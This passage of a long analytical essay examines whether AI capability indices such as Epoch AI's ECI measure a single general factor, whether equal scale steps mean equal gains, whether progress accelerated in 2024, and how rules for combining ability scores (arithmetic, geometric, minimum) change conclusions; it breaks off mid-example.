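One of his arguments for specialisation beneath the general factor is also weaker than it looks. When he removes the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations become negative and the average is −0.24, but the arithmetic almost guarantees a result like this. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero, and one can be high only if others are low. If the remainders vary by similar amounts,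 their average correlation is about $-1/(5-1)$, or −0.25, whatever the models are like. The pattern of individual correlations is more informative. For instance, what remains of the scores on competition maths and on graduate-level science still has a positive correlation of 0.59.

### How much of the general factor is size?

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) studied 4,395 open models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language tasks. A single factor accounted for 72% of the variance the parts had in common. Models can differ greatly in size, even when released on the same day, and a curve based on the number of parameters accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

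Kearns then adjusted every score for size, as Krakauer had for date, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but the tasks still correlate about as strongly as human cognitive tests do.

Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is a proxy for an AI model's size, and that it disappears in a statistical model that accounts for size. The detailed results don't support the second claim. The preferred statistical model differs from ordinary factor analysis in two ways. It lets size influence the abilities, and it transforms the scores so that differences near the floor and ceiling count for more. Its three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance, so no single one dominates. But the shares are almost the same with the transformation alone (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation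 apparently broke up the dominant factor.

The preferred model also predicted scores on a held-out task somewhat better than the main alternative, which uses principal components. Its average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Two tests with opposite results

Indices such as the one from Artificial Analysis now include benchmarks of paid work, on the assumption that these measure something other tests miss. Zhu (2026) checks this assumption in two ways in *One Capability or Many?*, using the company's leaderboard from 6 July 2026.

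The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each one model at one effort setting. Of these, 421 had enough scores to enter the study, but the main findings depend on the 96 that had results on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu counts four of the benchmarks as economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. In the last two, a model uses software tools to complete multi-step tasks. Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds in advance, but according to the file records, the plan predates the data by only 59 minutes.

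The structural test looks for a separate economic factor. Parallel analysis kept only one factor. A single factor accounts for all of the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three to measure how dominant the first was. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. Release date explained about half of the variation in models' scores on this factor ($R^2$ = 0.505), and adjusting for date reduced the factor's share to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7.

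After the adjustment, parallel analysis still kept one factor, so by the rule fixed in advance there is no separate economic factor. Extracting three factors anyway does group all four economic benchmarks together. But the group also includes AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, which has a higher loading than two of the economic benchmarks, so "economic" is at best a loose name for what these tests share.

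The predictive test works differently:

1. Hide the scores on one economic benchmark.
2. Summarise each model's results on the other eleven, either as a plain average or as scores on three factors.
3. Use part of the data to learn how each summary relates to the hidden benchmark.
4. Predict the hidden scores of the remaining models, and compare the errors.

Zhu recalculated the factors for each round without the hidden benchmark or the models to be predicted, so that no information leaked into the prediction. Predictions from the plain average had an $R^2$ of 0.771, and those from the three factors had an $R^2$ of 0.808. The 95% interval for the improvement excludes zero, and the result was nearly the same with only one configuration per model.

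The improvement is about a sixth of what the average had left unexplained. The three factors also did better on seven of the eight other benchmarks, so the improvement isn't specific to economic ones. Zhu hid only one benchmark at a time, so the other economic benchmarks were always available to help with the prediction. Measuring what the economic group adds as a whole would require hiding all four at once.

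The result also depends on the prediction method. The figures above come from ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large coefficients. Zhu also tried random forests and gradient boosting, which predict by repeatedly splitting the models into groups. With these methods, the plain average predicted all four economic benchmarks better than the three factors did. Both methods were less accurate than ridge regression even when they used the average, and 96 configurations is little data for them, so ridge regression is probably the better guide. But Zhu's plan didn't say which method to use, so the prediction result is less firmly tied to the plan than the structural finding.

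### Why both results can be right

The structural test requires a much larger effect than the predictive test. In a table of 96 configurations and 12 benchmarks, chance alone can produce a second component that explains 13% of the variation. The observed second component explained less than 8%, so parallel analysis discarded it. It would also discard a real but modest difference between models' strengths. The predictive test can detect such a difference if accounting for it consistently reduces the errors.

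The number of factors found also depends on how many models are tested. With more models, chance produces smaller components, so a minor factor qualifies more easily. This probably helps explain why parallel analysis kept five factors in Kearns's data, which covered 4,395 models, and only one in Zhu's. The rule for keeping factors can matter just as much. Zhu cites another 2026 study that used a more permissive rule and found eight factors in results from only 60 models.

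Transforming the scores doesn't settle whether one number is enough. In Zhu's data, a transformation similar to the one that broke up Kearns's dominant factor raised the first factor's share to 91.8%.

A plain average of benchmark scores predicted 77% of the variation in a hidden benchmark, but release timing and scale predicted 46% without any benchmark scores. Buyers usually choose among models released within a few months of each other. The release date is little help in that choice, and the average is likely to predict less than it did across the whole leaderboard. The separate benchmark scores are therefore more useful to buyers than one would expect from the 77% figure.

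### What happens when people join the scale

All of these studies compare models with other models. A single scale works much less well when it also includes people. Most people score almost perfectly on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single scale can't fit these results, because whoever ranks higher on it should do better on both tests.

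A September 2026 extension of the ECI scores each test-taker on four abilities instead of one. It covers AI models and nine levels of human performance, from the average person to committees of experts. Benchmarks depend on the four abilities in different proportions, and each ability is named after the benchmarks that depend on it most exclusively.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, end of August 2026 |
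|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human level |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but no leading model has taken the main tests |

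The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-axis version. It needs strong assumptions because the table of test-takers and benchmarks is only 6% full. The method has to estimate four abilities from about six scores for the average test-taker.

With no extra assumptions, repeated runs of the fitting program produced two different sets of axes. The runs still produced different axes after the researchers required experts to be at least as good as less expert people on every axis. When they added a weaker assumption, that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the previous one, all the runs produced the same four axes. With three axes and the same assumptions, the runs again produced different results.

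Even in the final version, four of the ten runs placed people and 18 older or smaller models differently from the other six. The six put the best models above the average person on fluid intelligence, while the four put them below. Both groups of runs fitted the scores equally well, so the data don't show which is right. One axis is clearly too few to describe people and models together, but the evidence for exactly four axes is much weaker.

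### Why a common factor need not be a cause

Krakauer separates two claims that the phrase "general intelligence" tends to combine. The first is that test scores are correlated and a single component summarises them well. The second is that a single ability causes the correlations. The evidence for the first claim is strong, for language models as for people, but psychologists have proposed ways to explain it without a single ability for a century.

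One of the oldest theories, proposed by Godfrey Thomson in 1916, is that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small skills. Suppose there are 100 independent skills of equal importance, and each test uses a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25 skills, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. This is roughly the correlation between human cognitive tests, even though the example includes no general ability. According to another theory, mutualism, separate abilities help each other develop, so they rise together.

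Language models' scores may also share a common factor because their training data overlap and developers work towards the same well-known benchmarks. The factor also depends on which test-takers are included. If researchers add people's scores to a table of model scores, the correlation between ARC-AGI and GPQA falls, even though the models haven't changed.

An experiment could get closer to the cause. A developer could take two copies of one model, train one further in coding, and test both on subjects the training didn't cover. If a single ability lies behind all the scores and the training raised it, the trained copy should improve on every test, and most on those with the highest loadings.

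In the study by Burnell and colleagues, models that had gone through instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). If the tuning caused both differences, it raised one ability and lowered another, which a change in a single general ability could not do. But the tuned and untuned models may have differed in other ways, so these correlations don't establish that tuning was the cause.

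## Do equal steps on a capability scale mean equal gains?

A scale that ranks models correctly may still get the distances between them wrong. Claims that AI progress is steady, speeding up or slowing down depend on those distances, because they compare gains in different periods. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, made such a comparison in November 2026, when it assessed whether AI had sped up research at Anthropic. According to Globaia, METR's benchmark trend came from Anthropic's version of the ECI.

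Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that no existing measure of AI can support claims about distances in capability. Inferring general capability from a test score takes two steps, from the score to the skill tested and from that skill to capability in general. A ranking can survive both steps even if the relations are loose. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but not necessarily 50% better. Distances survive only if both relations are nearly exact, as they are when a stopwatch measures how fast someone runs 100 metres.

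### Where the distances come from

The ECI gets its distances from the S-shaped curve in its equation, a *logistic* curve. The general name for a curve in this role is a *link function*. Solving the equation for the gap shows how far a score of $p$ puts a model above the benchmark's difficulty:

$$C_m - D_b = \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Other curves that rise from 0% to 100% give different distances for the same scores. The table compares a gain in the middle of a benchmark with a gain near its ceiling. Each curve has its own unit, so only the ratio between the two gains can be compared across curves.

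| Link function | From 50% to 73% | From 95% to 99% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 0.99 | 1.65 | 1.66 |
| Normal curve | 0.61 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Straight line, cut off at 0% and 100% | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The last few percentage points count for more than the climb from 50% to 73% if we use the logistic curve, but only about a sixth as much as that climb if we use the straight line. Both fitted Ho and colleagues' benchmark scores about equally well, so we can't tell from these data which is right.

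The choice of link function affects the ECI less than it affects a single benchmark, because a model that scores 99% on one benchmark usually scores somewhere in the middle on another, where the curves are more alike. Lewis accepts that a different link function would mostly change fine detail, such as the gap between two consecutive releases. He is more concerned about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the scores would determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

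In the ECI's equation, equal steps have an exact meaning. On any given benchmark, a five-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor wherever the model starts. With the slopes given earlier, that factor is 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI. If all benchmarks had the same slope, the factor would be the same on every one. Lewis grants that this would be a true interval scale, but it would measure success at answering benchmark questions. Someone would still have to show that equal gains in those odds are equal gains in mathematics or programming.

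### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It reached this figure as follows:

1. Calculate ECI scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025.
2. Keep only the models that set a new record, which leaves 17.
3. Fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 possible dates for it.
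4. Choose the date that gives the smallest errors, and compare the result with a single straight line.

Two lines fit the data best when the slope changed on 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85. Epoch AI resampled the data and got a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for this ratio. Two lines scored better than one in about 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity.

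With so few record-setting models, a bend can appear by chance. Ho and colleagues found a similar speed-up of 1.95 times with an earlier version of the scale, just under their chosen detection threshold of 2. On simulated data in which progress never sped up, their method falsely detected a speed-up 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible changes for further investigation.

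Later data suggest a steady pace since the change. Epoch AI now says the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first *reasoning models* in September 2024. These models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year.

The figure of 6 depends heavily on one early model, GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. The next model to set a record in Epoch AI's table, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 0.3 points more almost a year later. Over the following year, the best score for a non-reasoning model rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. On these figures, progress in non-reasoning models had already sped up before reasoning models arrived, which would fit a breakpoint in April 2024. But GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so an error in its score may partly explain the small gain in the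 first year.

### Did the tests change instead?

Benchmark makers design tests that can distinguish between current models. When developers began working on reasoning in 2024, many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning also appeared. Lewis argues that this could make steady progress look like acceleration.

Suppose models steadily gain 15 points a year in reasoning and 5 in everything else. An index that weights the two equally rises by 10 points a year. If new benchmarks raise the weight on reasoning to 80%, the index rises by 13 points a year because it gives more weight to the area where models were already improving faster, even though they are improving at the same rate as before in both areas.

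Lewis finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. This fits his explanation, since tests that match models' main strengths should separate the models more sharply. He calls the evidence far from conclusive. The slopes could also be steeper if the new benchmarks' tasks were more alike in difficulty.

The main defence of the speed-up is that it appears in several measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four:

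| Measure | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|
| ECI | Yes |
| METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Yes |
| An index built from maths benchmarks | Yes |
| An index built from WeirdML V2 | No |

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, checked how well they predicted the following months, then added the next observation and repeated. On the three measures where progress sped up, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain. A burst of small releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI also varied how it treated release dates, and its main conclusions held.

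However, the three measures aren't independent. The maths index uses benchmarks that are also in the ECI, and all three rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in fields where answers are harder to check automatically.

METR's measure may share the ECI's problem with changing tests. It combines very short software tasks with much longer ones. A long task requires many steps to go right, so small differences in reliability matter more. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate rises by 5 percentage points on a one-step task but by 25 on a ten-step task, from 35% to 60%. Lewis points out that the trend steepens at about the level where models have mastered the short tasks and begin to make progress on the long ones.

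WeirdML could support either side. Lewis treats it as a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so his explanation predicts no speed-up there. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on WeirdML's unusual conditions, which allow five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes any change hard to detect.

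There is fairly good evidence that the index began rising faster around 2024. To show that the models themselves improved faster, researchers would need scores for models from before and after 2024 on the same tests, including tests outside mathematics and programming. Few benchmarks cover such a wide range of models without saturating.

### Two charts of the same progress

The ECI has risen in roughly a straight line since late 2024, while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. One chart suggests steady improvement and the other an explosion, but the two measures have nearly the same mathematical form. METR's version of the equation is

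$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for a task, and $h$ is the model's time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. Lewis observes that $\log h$ serves as the model's capability and $\log t$ as the task's difficulty. If capability rises linearly on this scale, the time horizon in minutes grows exponentially. But METR measures difficulty by timing people, while the ECI has to infer it from the models' scores.

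Ho and colleagues tested the relation directly. They took the models that had both a capability estimate and a time horizon, apparently about 26 of them, fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on 60% of the models, and kept the rest for validation. The $R^2$ was 0.85. The resulting formula, with the time horizon in minutes, is

$$h = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

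It implies that the time horizon doubles with every 4.5 ECI points. At a steady 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. Single benchmarks usually predicted the time horizon less well, with a median $R^2$ of 0.62 for the 18 that had enough data.

The two charts show much of the same progress, but a conversion from one to the other can be badly wrong for a particular developer's models. The five Claude models that appear in both Ho and colleagues' list of capability estimates and Epoch AI's copy of METR's results all have time horizons 1.3 to 2.3 times as long as the formula predicts. The formula predicts about 43 minutes for Claude Opus 4, but METR measured 86. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so the gap probably reflects the Claude models' strength in coding.

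Which of two advances looks bigger depends on the choice of axis. The next table compares GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 using the same two sources, although the sources tested different versions of GPT-3 and ran GPT-5 at different effort settings.

| Scale | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability units | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.6 |
| Time horizon, in minutes | 5.2 | 132 | 25 |
| Time horizon, in doublings | 5.2 | 4.7 | 0.9 |

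The move to GPT-5 was 25 times as large as the move to GPT-4 on one scale, but slightly smaller than it on another. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that many people were less impressed by GPT-5. They suggest that OpenAI's many releases between the two models made the step seem smaller, or that their own estimates for the oldest models are unreliable.

Lewis thinks counting doublings of a model's time horizon comes closer to what people mean by capability than counting minutes does. Studies of human test-takers suggest that the time a task takes grows exponentially with its difficulty for the person doing it, so a task that takes ten times as long need not be ten times as hard. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719, so counting minutes also leads to the odd conclusion that one update added more capability than all AI progress up to Opus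 4.5.

Minutes may still be the better unit for someone who pays for work by the hour, if the model can do the whole job. But whether the time horizon is accelerating depends on the scale, because any exponential growth accelerates when plotted in minutes. Epoch AI took logarithms before looking for a speed-up, so its finding means that the doubling time has shortened.

### When distances turn into prices

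Zhu's price index, introduced earlier, shows what happens when a calculation depends on distances. Zhu fitted a capability scale to 4,605 benchmark scores from 782 models and combined it with 21,024 posted prices. The method, called a *hedonic* index, estimates how much buyers pay for an extra unit of capability, then subtracts the value of the improvement in the models on sale:

$$\text{change in adjusted log price} = \text{change in average log price} - \beta \times \text{change in average capability}$$

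where $\beta$ is the increase in log price for one more unit of capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the average log price of the benchmarked models rose by 0.07 a year. The estimated yearly fall of 0.51 therefore comes entirely from the capability term.

Zhu then checked the ten benchmarks that connect older models to newer ones on the scale. As planned, he tested whether models from different periods but with the same overall capability scored differently on each benchmark. Nine benchmarks had enough data, and six of those showed a difference. Newer models may have seen the answers in training, though a real improvement in the particular skills those benchmarks test could produce the same pattern.

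Removing the six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking, but it roughly halved the capability term under two of Zhu's three treatments of measurement error. The gap between older and newer models probably shrank relative to the gaps between models on sale at the same time. If the whole scale had shrunk evenly, the estimated price of one unit would have risen to compensate, leaving the capability term unchanged. Across the three treatments, with and without the six benchmarks, the estimated fall in price ranges from 29% to 59% a year.

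### Forecasts that survive a change of scale

If another scale replaced the ECI, keeping every model in the same order but stretching some distances and shrinking others, forecasts about order would be unaffected. "Some model will beat Claude Fable 5's score before July 2027" would have the same outcome on both scales. So would a forecast that the best model will reach a fixed level by a given date, as long as the level is converted to the new scale. Defining the level by a named model or a benchmark result is safest, because Epoch AI's refits can change the level's ECI score.

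Claims such as "next year's gain will be larger than this year's" and "the gap between the two leading developers will halve" can be true on one scale and false on another. Extrapolation also depends on the scale, even when the forecast is about a fixed level. If the best score was 130, 140 and 150 in three successive years, a straight line predicts 160 for the next. On a scale that doubles with every 10 points, the same scores become 1, 2 and 4. A straight line through the last two predicts 6, which converts back to about 156. Past predictions can show which scale works better for forecasting, as in Epoch AI's comparison of curves, but trends can be straight on a scale where equal steps are not equal gains.

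Stretching a capability scale doesn't change gaps measured in time. In Epoch AI's table, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026. The first model to score higher was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released a little over four months earlier. Kimi K3 is therefore about four months behind on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. The estimate is still uncertain because the two models' 90% intervals overlap, and a different set of benchmarks could change the order.

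## Can strength in one area make up for weakness in another?

Unlike an arithmetic mean, a geometric mean penalises uneven scores, and an index that counts only the lowest score penalises them more. Suppose one AI system scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on four abilities, and another scores 0.7 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.7, but the first system's geometric mean is about 0.52 and its lowest score is 0.1, while the second system gets 0.7 on both measures.

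| Rule | Lopsided system | Balanced system |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.70 |

### Which jobs fit which rule?

Each rule describes a different kind of work. Suppose a firm gives each system 100 jobs.

The arithmetic mean fits *substitutable* skills. Both systems finish about 70 jobs if each job needs only one of the four skills, the jobs are spread evenly across those skills, and the firm values all finished jobs equally.

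The geometric mean is appropriate when success depends on the product of the skill scores. If every job has four steps that each need a different skill, and failures at different steps are unrelated, the chance of finishing a job is the product of the four scores. The lopsided system then finishes about 7 jobs in 100, and the balanced one finishes 24. The geometric mean is the fourth root of this product, so it ranks the systems correctly, but the lopsided system's score of 0.52 is far higher than the share of jobs it finishes, about 0.07.

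The minimum fits cases where the weakest area limits the overall result. If each score is the share of the day's documents that one stage of a production line can handle, the line finishes only as many as its slowest stage can. Out of 100 documents, the lopsided system finishes 10 and the balanced one finishes 70.

The choice of rule also affects which improvements raise the overall score most. Raising the lopsided system's worst score from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much to its arithmetic mean as raising one of its best from 0.9 to 1.0. But improving the worst score raises the geometric mean to 0.62, compared with 0.53 for improving one of the best. It also doubles the minimum, which improving one of the best scores leaves unchanged.

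### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It uses ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis of mental tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and the AGI score is the total.

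| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 or 5 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57 or 58** |

Published totals for GPT-5 differ by one percentage point. The paper's summary table lists 5 for working memory and 58% overall, but the detailed working memory scores add up to 4, which would make the total 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues give 57% on the project's website, which still listed no model newer than GPT-5 in August 2026. The score also depends on the grader, because the framework describes tasks for people to assess rather than a fixed automatic test.

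Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep learning from experience, such as remembering an address from earlier in the day or a formatting rule from earlier in the week. GPT-5 scores zero on it, yet its total score is more than half the maximum.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a high total can hide a serious weakness. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its performance, and warn that a system could score 90% while having a kind of amnesia. They defend equal weights as a way to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

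The definition rules out such trade-offs only at a score of 100%, which requires full marks on every ability. A system at 95% could have only half marks on one ability, a system at 90% could have a zero, and a system at 50% could have five zeros. Some readers describe the definition as stricter than this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads it as requiring parity with people across the whole profile, and Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, calls the score "non-compensatory in spirit".

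A forecast about a high score is therefore also a forecast about the weakest ability. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Such a model would need more than half marks for memory storage, although a model can be "halfway to AGI" with none.

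### A score that penalises gaps

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes combining the same ten scores with a family of means:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$ and $n$ is the number of abilities. The exponent $p$ controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at $p = 1$, approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and gives the still stricter harmonic mean at $p = -1$. As $p$ falls without limit, it approaches the minimum. Fourati doesn't choose one value, but averages the results from −1 to 1:

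$$\text{coherence score} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p\,dp$$

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean ($p = 1$) | 27% | 58% |
| $p = 0.5$ | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean ($p = 0$) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% |

Fourati argues that abilities depend on one another, as they do in people, whose reasoning suffers if their working memory is poor. But GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage and still gets full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, so the lack of memory storage evidently doesn't hold it back on those tests. It could still hold the model back on a project that lasts several weeks.

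Strength in one area can also make up for some weaknesses in another. Developers compensate for a model's missing long-term memory by giving it a very large context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and filling it with, say, a whole code base. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say this one fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context.

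Fourati supports the coherence score by comparing it with benchmark results. GPT-5's coherence score of 24% is closer than 58% to its results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's coherence score of 7% is close to its 6% on another reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence because it covers only two models and uses a different benchmark for each. GPT-5.1, a successor to GPT-5, scores from 1% to 94% on the 17 benchmarks Fourati analyses elsewhere in the paper, so some benchmark will match almost any figure.

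### What happens near zero

A single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the published results match a floor of one millionth of full marks. Recalculating GPT-5's scores with other values for memory storage shows how much depends on this choice:

| Memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
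| 0.0001% (the floor) | 58% | 16% | 24% |
| 1% | 58% | 39% | 36% |
| 30% | 61% | 55% | 55% |

More than half of the rise in the geometric mean comes from the first percentage point of memory storage. Testers would need hundreds of questions to distinguish a system that succeeds 1% of the time from one that never does. The Human Development Index has the same weakness, which is why its switch to a geometric mean led it to place such a low monetary value on an extra year of life in the poorest countries.

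Near-zero scores can also decide rankings based on a geometric mean. On Fourati's 17 benchmarks, GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58.2% to 56.5%, but a lower geometric mean, 40% to 42%. The reversal comes from a test of how well models understand computer screens, on which GPT-5.1 scores 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. Without that test, GPT-5.1 leads on the geometric mean too, 46% to 43%. On a set of very hard contest problems, the models score 1.0% and 1.6%. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it affects the geometric mean as much as a difference between 50% and 80% on another test.

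The result also depends on how finely the index maker divides each ability. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is a weighted sum of its scores on five narrower skills, including a zero for adapting to unstated rules. Fourati finds that using a weighted geometric mean instead lowers the 70% to 19%, and lowers auditory processing from 60% to almost nothing. Fourati concludes that even 24% overall is an upper bound. But almost any ability will include something the system can't do if it is divided finely enough.

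Chojecki's own index takes a weighted geometric mean of ten measures, such as planning and autonomy. To reach a higher level, a system must also meet minimum requirements for memory, retrieval and reasoning. A minimum requirement stops strengths elsewhere from hiding a serious gap, and it doesn't exaggerate differences near zero. But someone has to choose the cut-off, and systems just above and just below it may be almost identical.

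### When sound parts don't make a sound whole

All these rules assume that the parts belong in one calculation. Reynolds gives several reasons why they may not.

One problem is that the parts of an index may not be *commensurable*, meaning measurable in a common unit. Putting two measures on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make their steps equivalent. For example, a change of 0.10 in benchmark accuracy doesn't matter to the same degree as a change of 0.10 in the chance that a legal memo contains a serious error.

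Another is *projectibility*, or whether a result from observed cases extends to particular unobserved ones. A model that answers legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at questions that come with the texts. Both descriptions fit every test result, but they lead to different predictions when a lawyer asks the model to find the current law.

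Reynolds illustrates both problems with invented figures for legal research. A model answers 90% of questions correctly when it has the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in memos from a tool that searches for cases. Despite these high rates, a fifth of the final memos are defective if the search misses a binding case on 20% of requests and the lawyers don't check for missing cases. The 90% and 99% figures are still accurate, because neither study measured missing cases.

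Combining results can fail even when both studies measure the same thing on the same requests. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of defective drafts across two systems. The stronger system's errors are mostly missing cases, which are hard to spot, while the weaker one invents citations that any reviewer would catch. With 100 drafts from each, the figures might be:

| | Stronger system | Weaker system |
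|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 10 | 50 |
| Caught by reviewers | 4 | 50 |
| Left, if reviewers caught 90% from each | 1 | 5 |
| Actually left | 6 | 0 |

The average catch rate is correct, but using it for each system separately predicts the wrong winner.

Reynolds also asks which trade-offs are acceptable, using an invented study of an employment-law firm. Before testing its research tool, the firm decides that it must be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos have a serious defect. It also sets a red line: no final memo may contain a citation that leads nowhere, however good the rest of the work is.

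| Type of request | Defective drafts | Defective after review | Memos with dead citations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a termination clause enforceable? | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | 0 | Passes |
| How much notice is reasonable? | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | 2 | Fails |

Averaging the two types gives a defect rate of 4.75%, which would rule out the tool even for termination clauses, where it passes. With a tolerance of 8% and no red line, the same average could have approved the tool for notice periods, where 9% of the reviewed memos are defective. The firm can measure how often each error occurs, but it has to decide which errors it will accept in exchange for other benefits. Even the red line doesn't guarantee safety, because the true rate of dead citations could still be about 1.5% when a review of 200 memos finds none.

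### What would show which rule is right?

The rules imply different outcomes when one skill improves. Suppose a job depends on two skills, both at 0.4, and a developer raises first one and then the other to 0.8.

| How the skills combine | Start | One skill raised | Both raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

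If the skills substitute for each other, both improvements bring the same gain. If they multiply, the later improvement brings twice as much as the earlier one. If the weakest skill sets the limit, the earlier improvement brings nothing. Researchers would have to measure the gains in something that matters in itself, such as finished jobs, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum and would make skills that multiply look like substitutes.

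Systems that are strong in one area and weak in another are more informative to compare than existing models, whose abilities tend to rise together. Most rules therefore rank existing models similarly. For example, researchers could run the same model with and without a long-term memory system, on jobs lasting an hour and jobs lasting several weeks. They could then estimate $p$ for each kind of job from the results instead of choosing it in advance. If memory made no difference to the short jobs but determined whether the model could finish the long ones, no single value of $p$ would suit both.

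## Do capability indices predict what happens outside the tests?

The ECI and the Artificial Analysis index don't include finished jobs, revenue or published software, so these outcomes can show whether higher scores predict anything outside the tests. Predicting a hidden benchmark from other benchmarks is a weaker check, because all the scores come from the same kind of exercise. Zhu ran that weaker check and didn't study economic impact.

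### An index has to beat the calendar

AI developers' benchmark scores, revenue and computing power have all risen steeply since 2023, so they correlate for the same reason that scores on unrelated benchmarks can. An index helps a forecaster only if it improves on a forecast that uses nothing but the date. One way to find out is to fit this equation to a set of models:

$$\text{outcome}_m = a + b \times \text{date}_m + c \times \text{index}_m + \text{error}_m$$

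The coefficient $c$ measures how much the outcome improves with each extra index point, among models of the same age. An analyst estimates the equation on some of the models, predicts the outcome for the rest, and checks whether the errors are smaller than without the index.

Suppose six models attempt the same 100 freelance jobs:

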